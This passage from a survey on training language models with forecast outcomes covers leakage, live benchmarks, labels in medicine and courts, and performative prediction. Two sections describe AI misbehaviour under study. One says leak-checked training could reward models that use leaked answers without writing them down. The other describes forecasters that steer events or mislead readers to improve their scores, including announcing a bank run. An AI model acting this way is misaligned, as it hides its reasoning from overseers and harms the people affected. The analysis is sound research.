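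If the cutoff is earlier than stated, the only effect on training is that the developer discards some usable questions. But a researcher using the regression discontinuity method would look for a jump a year too late. The search also found that a model's cutoff varies with the kind of text. Of the documents released up to 2022, the corpus contained passages from 183 of 189 statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, presumably because news sites quote the statements more often. The search covered only the main stage of pretraining, and the model may have been trained on accounts of later decisions that used different wording.

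People outside the developer cannot search the pretraining text of most models, so researchers sometimes estimate whether a model has seen a document from the probability the model assigns to its words. Arunkumar and colleagues tested one such method on OLMo-2, for which they knew whether each document was in the training data. Among documents of the same type and year, the method did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. It mostly distinguished statements from minutes, and older language from newer.

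This matters for outcome training because some models, such as Qwen3, have no official cutoff. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release in April, while Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster only on events after the release. The release date is a reliable limit because the released weights can't have been trained on text written later.

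If Qwen3's pretraining text ran into early 2025, the test questions in *Future-as-Label* could have leaked along with the training questions, and scores would improve even if the model had only learned to rely on remembered outcomes. Before training, the model scored hardly better than it would have by answering 0.5 every time, which suggests that it remembered little. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, giving a remembered outcome a weight of only 0.1 in every prediction would have improved a score of 0.25 without leakage to about 0.20. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model was poorly calibrated before training and its score without leakage could have been worse than 0.25. Training could also make a model rely more on a memory that it had previously ignored. Testing the trained model on events after April 2025 would show how much of the improvement remains.

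OpenForecaster's test avoids this problem, but its training set includes events from January 2024 onward. If the pretraining text ended in mid-2024, as the models' outputs sometimes indicate, several months of training questions may have leaked. By the earlier calculation, the harm would be small if leaked questions made up only a minor share of the training data. Because the test covers later events, any harm would lower the reported score, not inflate it.

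### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested a much easier remedy, which is to tell a model to use only information from before a given date. They gave nine models 470 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told each model to imagine a cutoff earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on events before and after their real cutoffs. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, who cite the study, the instruction left a gap of 52 per cent between pretended and real ignorance. Some of that gap may not come from memory, since the study also compares scores before and after a cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie showed that such a comparison can't separate leakage from recency.

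Following the instruction also requires a model to place facts in time. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested this with historical events whose years the model could already state correctly. GPT-4.1 always put two events in the right order, but it ordered a list of five correctly in only 45 per cent of trials and a list of ten in 10 per cent. When a task required selecting presidents by an attribute and then sorting them, most errors came from the selection. GPT-5 made no errors on either task when it could reason at enough length before answering.

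Newer reasoning models can therefore probably apply a date to facts they have listed. Ignoring an outcome is harder, because a memory may affect a forecast even if the model never lists it. The student in the 0.33 example has only an impression that one answer is more likely, and it cannot date that impression.

Checking a model's written reasoning claim by claim catches some leaks that an instruction to respect the date doesn't prevent. Zhang and colleagues, who also measured leaked claims from search results, tested 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three of their models. They gave the models that instruction and no search, so any leaked claim had to come from pretraining. The table shows the share of each forecast's weight that rested on leaked claims.

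| Model | Events after the cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events before the cutoff, after the model reviewed its own claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.6% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The share was five to nine times higher for events the models could have read about. Reviewing the claims removed most of the excess for Qwen3.5 and had less effect on the other two models, but it hardly changed the forecasts' accuracy. Qwen3.5's Brier score went from 0.195 to 0.201, and the other models' scores stayed almost the same. Perhaps the leaked claims had never mattered much. The models may also have kept using the memory after removing it from their written reasoning, which this measure can't detect because it examines only what a model writes.

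The full method of Zhang and colleagues makes the final forecast from only the question and the claims that passed the check. They argue that this prevents any unchecked memory from influencing the answer. But a language model still makes the forecast, and its weights still contain whatever it learned in pretraining.

The same limitation would apply if a developer used such checks in training. If the program rejected every attempt whose reasoning contained a leaked claim and scored the rest against the outcome, the best scores on leaked questions would go to attempts that used the leaked information without writing it down. GRPO would then reinforce the behaviour that the check can't detect.

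## Tests on events that had not yet happened

A live test needs no checks for leaked answers, because neither the model's weights nor the articles it finds can contain a result that doesn't exist yet. Testers also don't have to trust a stated knowledge cutoff or the dates on web pages. They still have to choose questions with care, because some events have already happened when the question is asked, even though the official record isn't out yet.

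The main drawback of testing on future events is the wait for results. *ForecastBench* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, collects forecasts on new questions every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the institute explained that it needs about 50 days of predictions to estimate a system's performance reliably. GPT-5, which first took part on 31 August 2025, therefore could not join the leaderboard until 20 October. Questions about the distant future take far longer to resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the resolved questions have short horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how AI compares, but any new live test has this bias because short-term questions resolve first.

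Live samples are also small, and the questions change from round to round. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, but the published figures still change over time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the human forecasters' index on one type of question fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024. The index depends on the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, and that average had risen.

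### Training on the next day's events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used live questions for training as well as testing. Each day its program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on 18 April. A language model removes unsuitable questions, leaving about 2,000, and the program picks 500 of these to balance the subjects and avoid near-duplicates.

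At 20:00 the student receives questions that should resolve the next day. It makes four attempts at each, searching the web at least once per attempt, and the program stores its searches, reasoning and forecasts. At 20:30 the next evening, the program looks up the outcomes, rewards each stored attempt with the negative Brier score and updates the student with GRPO.

Over five days of observation, the program found no outcome for an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions, and it discarded them without checking again. That leaves about 320 questions a day, or roughly 2,600 over the eight days of training. At this rate, collecting the 5,120 training questions of *Future-as-Label* would take 16 days, and collecting OpenForecaster's 52,183 would take more than five months.

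Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved a copy of each after every day of training. They tested all nine versions of each model, including the untrained one, on the same 500 questions on a single day. Accuracy generally rose from one day's copy to the next, and the Brier score and calibration error fell. The models improved on most subjects. The paper plots these gains as curves, but its discussion doesn't include a summary number.

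Such a short run supports only limited conclusions. Even with 500 independent questions, an accuracy near 50 per cent would be uncertain by about four points either way, and questions about a single day are not independent, since one storm or one stock market fall can settle several. All the training questions resolved within a day or so, so the results do not show how well the training works for events months away. Many questions may also have had a low base rate, such as whether the temperature in Dallas would fall within a particular two-degree range, and a model could score better on these just by lowering all its forecasts.

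A second test suggests that the models learned more than that. On five consecutive days, Han and colleagues gave them up to 50 questions, including multiple-choice and numeric ones. All three models did better after training, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

It is less clear what the models learned, because they could search prediction markets. A model that learned to find the market price and repeat it would improve on every measure without getting better at judging events. Han and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but leave its effect for later work. They also didn't train a copy on past questions for comparison, so the study can't show that live training is good enough to justify waiting for outcomes. They cite the original form of GRPO, whose tendency towards overconfidence may take longer than eight days to appear.

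### ForecastBench and the market price

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round are generated from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human benchmark is a panel of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered one round in July 2024.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster panel. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis of equal accuracy. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value is weak evidence of equal accuracy, because a noisy comparison can also produce one. The institute says its comparison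 extrapolates from human forecasts made two years earlier, and it plans to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

Dominus, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined how much each entrant's forecasts added to the market price. The comparison used the price on the day forecasts were due, which is slightly harsh on entrants because they were given the price from ten days earlier. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's May entry and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

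Most of ordinary models' performance on these questions also comes from the price. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. A model can therefore rank high in a live test largely by using other people's forecasts.

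### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots and compares the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, the Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. The head-to-head score is based on the log score and is negative if the bots did worse. If the Pros gave an event a probability of 0.8, the bots gave it 0.7, and it happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13.

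| Tournament | Average score of the bot team against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The gap between the Pros and the bots had nearly closed by spring 2026, though Metaculus cautions that this doesn't prove a tie. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still ranked above every bot.

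The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026 a bot won it for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other bots came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. In the spring Cup, humans had come first and second and a bot from the company Preseen had come third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

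The win shows that bots now compete with strong human forecasters, but it's weak evidence about which bot is best. A Cup has only about fifty questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the top ten bots in the spring tournament had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide. If Cup scores vary as much from question to question, fifty questions would give intervals about 21 points wide, far wider than the gap between first and tenth place. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, likens the Cup results to exhibition matches. Many human entrants are not among the world's best forecasters, and no question runs longer than about four months.

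### Which leading systems were trained on outcomes

Few of the systems at the top of these rankings are known to have learned from outcomes.

| System | Live result | What its makers or the organisers report about training |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Liang's bot | Won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup | No outcome training reported |
| GreeneiBot2 | First of 173 bots in spring 2026 | Searches the web and combines several runs of commercial models |
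| Cassi | Top AI system on ForecastBench, July 2026 | Searches for news and combines several models |
| Mantic | Beat the Metaculus crowd in the autumn 2025 Cup; fourth among bots in spring 2026 | No fine-tuning in 2025; not stated for 2026 |
| xAI and Google DeepMind | Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, July 2026 | Not stated; the rules allow fine-tuning |
| Torchcast | Top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary board, July 2026 | Uses some models it trained itself, by an undisclosed method |
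| Lightning Rod's Foresight-v3 | Fourth on ForecastBench, by the company's account | Trained on outcomes |

Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot and beat four startups that had raised more than a combined $15 million. Bots in the Cup generally use the same commercial language models, to which their makers add searches, instructions and ways of combining forecasts. Mantic told readers of Thinking Machines that its 2025 results came from such a system. Mantic tested its outcome-trained version of gpt-oss-120b only on past questions and has published no results from that model in live competition.

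Developers can also use outcomes to improve a forecasting system without changing its weights. They rerun a bot on past questions with different instructions and keep the version that would have done best. Preseen is trying to score pundits on how their past predictions turned out, so that its forecasts can rely on the better ones. Platt scaling, which also needs resolved questions, improved bots' Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016 when Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) applied it to forecasts they had made live in the first half of 2025. Turtel and colleagues gained 0.025 by training on Polymarket questions, though the two figures come from different models and questions.

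### Lightning Rod's claims

Lightning Rod Labs has the longest live record of any company that says it trains on outcomes. Metaculus identifies its Foresight-32B with the model from *Future-as-Label*. The company lists these live results:

| Date | Model | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Foresight-32B | Best Brier score, calibration error and simulated profit among the models it tested on live Polymarket questions |
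| January 2026 | Foresight-32B | Top five on ForecastBench |
| February 2026 | Foresight-32B | First in sports on Prophet Arena |
| March 2026 | Foresight-v3 | First overall on Prophet Arena by Brier score |
| July 2026 | Foresight-v3 | Fourth on ForecastBench |

The company ran the August 2025 test itself. In *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions*, it said it had stopped relying on backtests alone because of the risk of leakage. It described its training method at the time as self-play, so the model it tested may differ from the one in *Future-as-Label*, which appeared five months later.

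The other results are better evidence because they come from outside benchmarks, but there is little confirmation from the organisers. The Forecasting Research Institute's July article names Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind among the leaders and doesn't mention Lightning Rod. The company could still have ranked fourth, as it claims, because the article doesn't list every system and the ranking changes daily. Metaculus repeats the February result from Prophet Arena, a University of Chicago benchmark based on prediction markets, but not the March result.

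Lightning Rod Labs reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that Foresight-v3 had an overall index of 67.7 on 6 July, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters, and that the superforecasters' lead was no longer statistically significant. Even if all these rankings are correct, Foresight didn't clearly beat the market, because Dominus found only two entries that came close, and neither was a Lightning Rod model.

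FutureX, another benchmark of unresolved questions, provides little evidence of how well outcome-trained models predict events that have not yet happened. OpenForecaster did well on it, but Chandak and colleagues tested the model after the events had resolved, so the result is a backtest.

### Where live results and backtests agree

The trained models in the Polymarket study did worse than the market, and most entries on ForecastBench did worse than a market price they could have copied. Results from both kinds of test also suggest that a fairly small trained model can compete with much larger ones. Foresight's live rankings, if accurate, are consistent with the backtest results in *Future-as-Label*.

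Backtests have been less reliable when they showed models outperforming people. Metaculus describes a study by Phan and colleagues in which a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The model's lead depended on Platt scaling, which the researchers hadn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and Halawi informally found that the lead disappeared on other questions. In all four of Metaculus's live comparisons in 2024 and 2025, the Pros finished ahead of the bots.

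Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the crowd's. The new prompt did so, but in the live autumn 2025 tournament it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old one. Chance may explain part of the gap, because a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among 65 Metaculus bots the following spring. The result still supports the earlier warning about crowd labels.

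Leaderboards can't isolate the effect of outcome training, because a system such as Foresight enters with its own instructions and sources of information, and no untrained version is entered for comparison. *FutureWorld* compared trained and untrained copies live, but only on small models and short-term questions. ForecastBench already runs each of its own test models twice, once with the market price and once without. A developer could similarly enter a model before and after training, and the difference between the two scores would measure how training affects accuracy on events that neither version could have read about.

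## Outcome labels in medicine and the courts

Hospitals and courts often record both an expert's judgement of a case and what happened afterwards. A radiologist reads a scan, and the patient's file may later contain a cancer diagnosis. A judge releases a defendant, who then appears for trial or doesn't. Researchers can therefore compare a model trained on outcomes with the experts who would otherwise have supplied its labels. These records also provide examples of how an accurately recorded outcome can still be a misleading training label.

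### Expert labels and later results

A well-known early example is the Google model in Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues' *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (2019), which predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer from current and earlier CT scans. Its labels came from later cancer diagnoses instead of radiologists' opinions of the images. The data included 45,856 screening exams from a national US trial, according to Health Imaging's *Google trains AI to predict lung cancer risk from CT scans*.

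According to the abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, the model had an AUROC of 0.944 on 6,716 cases from the trial and did about as well on 1,139 cases from elsewhere. When no earlier scan was available, it beat all six radiologists, with false positives lower by 11 percentage points and false negatives by 5. When the radiologists could see an earlier scan, they did as well as the model. Six radiologists are a small sample of the profession.

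Google later studied how such a model could assist radiologists, using existing scans from the United States and Japan (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, 2024). A 2026 review by Varela Betancourt, Acharya and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Screening*, covers validation and clinical use.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network using patients' own knee pain scores as labels. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but patients with the same grade can report very different amounts of pain, and patients from underserved groups report more pain on average. The study used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so its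 training still used experts' labels.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43 per cent. If the gap were 10 points on a pain scale, it would still be about 9.1 points among patients with equal grades and 5.7 among patients with equal network scores. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) overstates this result by describing the disparities as eliminated.

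A pain score isn't strictly an outcome label, because the patient already has the pain when the hospital takes the X-ray, but it adds information that the radiologist's grade lacks. Stress also affects how much pain people report. X-rays don't show stress, so its effect on the scores is mostly noise. If the images revealed a patient's background, however, the network could treat the effects of stress as knee damage.

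*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends outcome labels because training on clinicians' judgements limits a model to their performance. Burns and colleagues found that a student model can outperform its supervisor, so the limit isn't strict, but a model can't detect an error that all its supervisors share.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained one algorithm to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial and another to predict what the judge would decide. Comparing the two suggested that judges often treat noise as a sign of risk.

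*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms with ordinary people at predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They did equally well under the conditions of an earlier study, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn right away whether each prediction was correct. Outcomes apparently help people, as well as models, calibrate their judgement, but judges seldom learn them so quickly.

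Researchers are still training models on reoffending. In 2025, *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* presented models that predict general and violent reoffending. They were trained on a national database of convicted offenders and outperformed existing instruments.

### Predicting events during a hospital stay

The method of *Future-as-Label* also works on medical notes. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used MIMIC-III, a collection of anonymised records from one hospital's critical care patients. They chose a random moment in each of 702 admissions and gave the earlier notes to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, receive a blood transfusion or die, and then answered them from the later notes.

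This produced 6,900 questions, 6,400 for training and 500 for testing, with no patient in both sets. About 25 per cent of the questions resolved "yes". The researchers trained a small add-on to gpt-oss-120b using GRPO, with the log score as the reward.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast (24.8%) every time | 0.200 | not listed | not listed |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
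| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |

The untrained model's Brier score was no better than that of a forecaster who ignored the notes, although its AUROC shows that it could partly distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Subtracting the squared ECE, the rough correction used earlier for the news forecasts, lowers the untrained model's Brier score to about 0.183 and the trained model's to 0.144. Nearly three quarters of the improvement from training remains, and the rise in AUROC confirms that the model learned to rank risks better. This is stronger evidence of improved judgement than most of the news experiments provide.

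The tie with GPT-5 is less informative. The test has almost ten questions per admission, so it covers only about 51 hospital stays, and answers for the same stay can be related because a patient who deteriorates may need a ventilator, blood pressure drugs and dialysis at once. The difference of 0.0004 between the two models could easily be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues concede that MIMIC-III may have been in either model's pretraining data and that nobody thoroughly audited the automatic labels. They chose the final version of the model by its validation performance but list only training and test sets.

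Many of the labels also record decisions. Whether a patient starts a drug depends on the patient's condition and on the doctor's habits, so a student model that predicts it well has partly learned to imitate the doctors at one hospital. If they routinely gave a drug too late, the later notes would show that, and the model would learn to predict late treatment. Death doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion in the same way, though treatment affects it.

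### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this as the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that improving on judges is difficult because the judges' own decisions produced the data.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half have a relative in court who promises to bring them to trial. If released, 10 per cent of this half would miss trial, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The judge can see who has a relative there and releases only those 500 defendants, of whom 50 miss trial. A model trained on these outcomes and given only the files learns a probability of 50/500, or 10 per cent. Across all 1,000 defendants, the true rate is 30 per cent, so a court that released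 everyone on the model's advice would see three times as many missed trials as it expected. More data from the same judge wouldn't fix this error, even though every recorded outcome is accurate.

Without further assumptions, the share of defendants who would miss trial if released can only be placed between 5 per cent, if none of the 500 detained defendants would have missed trial, and 55 per cent, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such limits for cases where the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. An exact answer requires that release be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same file, and that everyone have some chance of release.

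Random assignment of cases to judges can narrow the range, because some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them miss trial. A strict judge releases 700 of a similar 1,000, and 130 miss trial. An algorithm can take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and detain the 200 it rates riskiest. If 90 of those 200 had missed trial, only 90 of the remaining 700 did. The algorithm would then have released as many people as the strict judge, with 40 fewer missed trials.

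Kleinberg and colleagues relied on this random assignment. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or detain 42 per cent fewer people with no more missed court dates, according to a digest by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance. These figures come from simulations of a policy that no court had tried. Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence, that a label for missed court dates doesn't capture.

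Other corrections also have weaknesses. Filling in the missing outcomes from similar people who were released would, in the example, give the detained defendants the same misleading 10 per cent. Another correction gives more weight to released people who resemble the detained. If a group has a 10 per cent chance of release, each released member can count as ten people, but if the chance is zero, there is nobody to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is common, because the cases experts find easiest to reject never receive an outcome label.

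The judge's private information may matter less than the example suggests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Treatment that changes the label

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients at high risk of a heart attack and 1,000 at low risk. Without treatment, 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second have one. A model trained on these outcomes forecasts 0.20 and 0.05, and doctors give the high-risk group a preventive drug, which cuts their rate to 8 per cent. The model now looks worse, with its AUROC down from 0.67 to 0.56, even though it helped prevent 120 heart attacks. If the clinic retrains the model on the new outcomes, the model will forecast 0.08 for these patients.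 Doctors who took that as the risk without treatment might stop prescribing the drug.

Treatment decisions can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to terminal cancer patients only if a model predicts that they are likely to live another six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model recommends against treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

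The numbers in this table are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone is treated | Model's forecast | Survival when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 0.7 | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 0.5 | 30% (untreated) |

Following the model leads to 20 more deaths, yet its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups. Retraining on the new outcomes would lower the survival forecast for fast-growing tumours to 0.3, which would appear to justify withholding treatment.

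So whether a change in accuracy is good or bad depends on whom the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for choosing treatments. If the forecast of 0.5 for fast-growing tumours had remained correct after the hospital stopped treating them with radiotherapy, the radiotherapy would have made no difference.

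They conclude that developers should take account of how doctors treated the patients in the training data, and that accuracy alone can't justify introducing a model. A trial that randomly assigns patients to doctors with or without the model would measure whether it helps patients. The model being trained would need to forecast survival both with and without radiotherapy, but each patient's record contains only one of those outcomes.

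### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Sometimes the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that identified patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients historically had less access to care, so their costs were lower, which the algorithm treated as a sign of better health.

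In a simplified example, each point of illness leads to $1,000 of care for patients with good access and $600 for patients with poor access. A programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. Patients with good access therefore qualify above 9 points, and patients with poor access only above 15. The model can predict every patient's cost perfectly and still cause this difference, so neither a better scoring rule nor more data would reveal the problem.

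The remedy is to predict something closer to illness, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. They cautioned that their findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre.

Courts have a similar problem because police records contain arrests, not crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding information to a risk score can make it worse. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two equally large neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent. A model without people's addresses forecasts 7.5 per cent for everyone, which is too low as an estimate of crime but gives people with the same risk the same score. Adding addresses makes the forecasts of arrest more accurate, but it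 wrongly makes one neighbourhood look twice as dangerous as the other.

Checking a proxy requires some independent measure of what it stands for, such as a direct assessment of health in a sample of patients.

### Forecasts that change the event

In the hospital examples, the forecast changed the outcome through a doctor's decision. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), develops a general theory of such cases and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong. In a hypothetical example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), an app recommends a road as the fastest, and so many drivers take it that it becomes slower.

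The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied in the 1950s that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will still come true after it is published (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

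An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a fixed point differs from the forecast with the best score. Suppose that a struggling firm defaults with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × (p − 0.5), where p is the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 0.60, 63 per cent of such firms default. It retrains and forecasts 0.63, and the rate rises to 63.9 per cent. With further retraining, the forecast settles at about 0.643, where it matches the default rate and the expected Brier score is 0.230. If the bank forecasts 0.75 instead, its expected score improves to 0.225, even though the forecast is above the actual default rate of 67.5 per cent and about three more firms in every hundred default than at the fixed point.

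This can happen because proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast can't influence the outcome's true probability, q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. If the forecast can move q, the forecaster can lower its expected Brier score by pushing q towards 0 or 1, where the random part of the score, q(1 − q), is smaller. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which improves a forecast of the world as it is.

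Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes the probability p, readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are fixed points. The formula gives these expected Brier scores.

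| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An AI that chose its forecast to maximize its expected score would announce that a bank run was certain, and the announcement would very probably cause one. The score doesn't count the harm to the bank's customers.

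Training on past events doesn't directly reward this, because nobody could have reacted to forecasts that the student made after the events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best in use. A model trained only on history might also generalise badly once its forecasts can influence events.

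### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep retraining on new outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a fixed point if the outcomes respond mildly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. In the loan example, each round of retraining closes 70 per cent of the remaining distance to the fixed point, 0.643.

Retraining can converge to a bad result. In the bank run example, retraining that starts from a forecast of 0.55 settles at 0.1, and retraining that starts from 0.65 settles at 0.9. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can lead to the model with the worst loss on the outcomes it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be well calibrated on those outcomes and still have the worst possible loss, so checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem.

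A different scoring rule can help with yes/no questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events in his theoretical model. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best forecast as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. However, these rules weight some probabilities far more heavily than others. Suppose a forecast moves the event's probability by at most half as much as the forecast changes, and the developer tolerates an error of 0.01. By their formula, accuracy near two thirds then matters about 360 times as much as accuracy near one half, so a model might learn little about probabilities near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

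Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take, such as the chance of survival with and without radiotherapy. Each forecast already assumes an action, so it can't change the outcome through the reader's choice. But it can still influence which action the reader picks. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. An honest forecaster leads the reader to choose A and has an expected log score of −0.69. A forecaster who claims that A succeeds with probability 0.2 leads the reader to choose B, whose result is easier to predict, and has a better expected score of −0.56.

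The decision-maker can remove that incentive by sometimes choosing at random among all the actions, so that any forecast might be tested. Random choices would also supply the missing labels for detained defendants and untreated patients, but few judges or doctors could justify releasing a dangerous person or withholding a treatment at random.

Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other instead. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so steering the reader towards a predictable action raises everyone's accuracy and gives nobody an advantage. In the example, a forecaster who lies about A risks losing to a rival who reports the truth. Hudson proves that these scores let the reader identify and choose the best action, assuming at first that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, models trained this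 way didn't learn to manipulate, and the training also removed manipulation learned in earlier training. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models forecasting real events.

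## Evidence on questions that no later event settles

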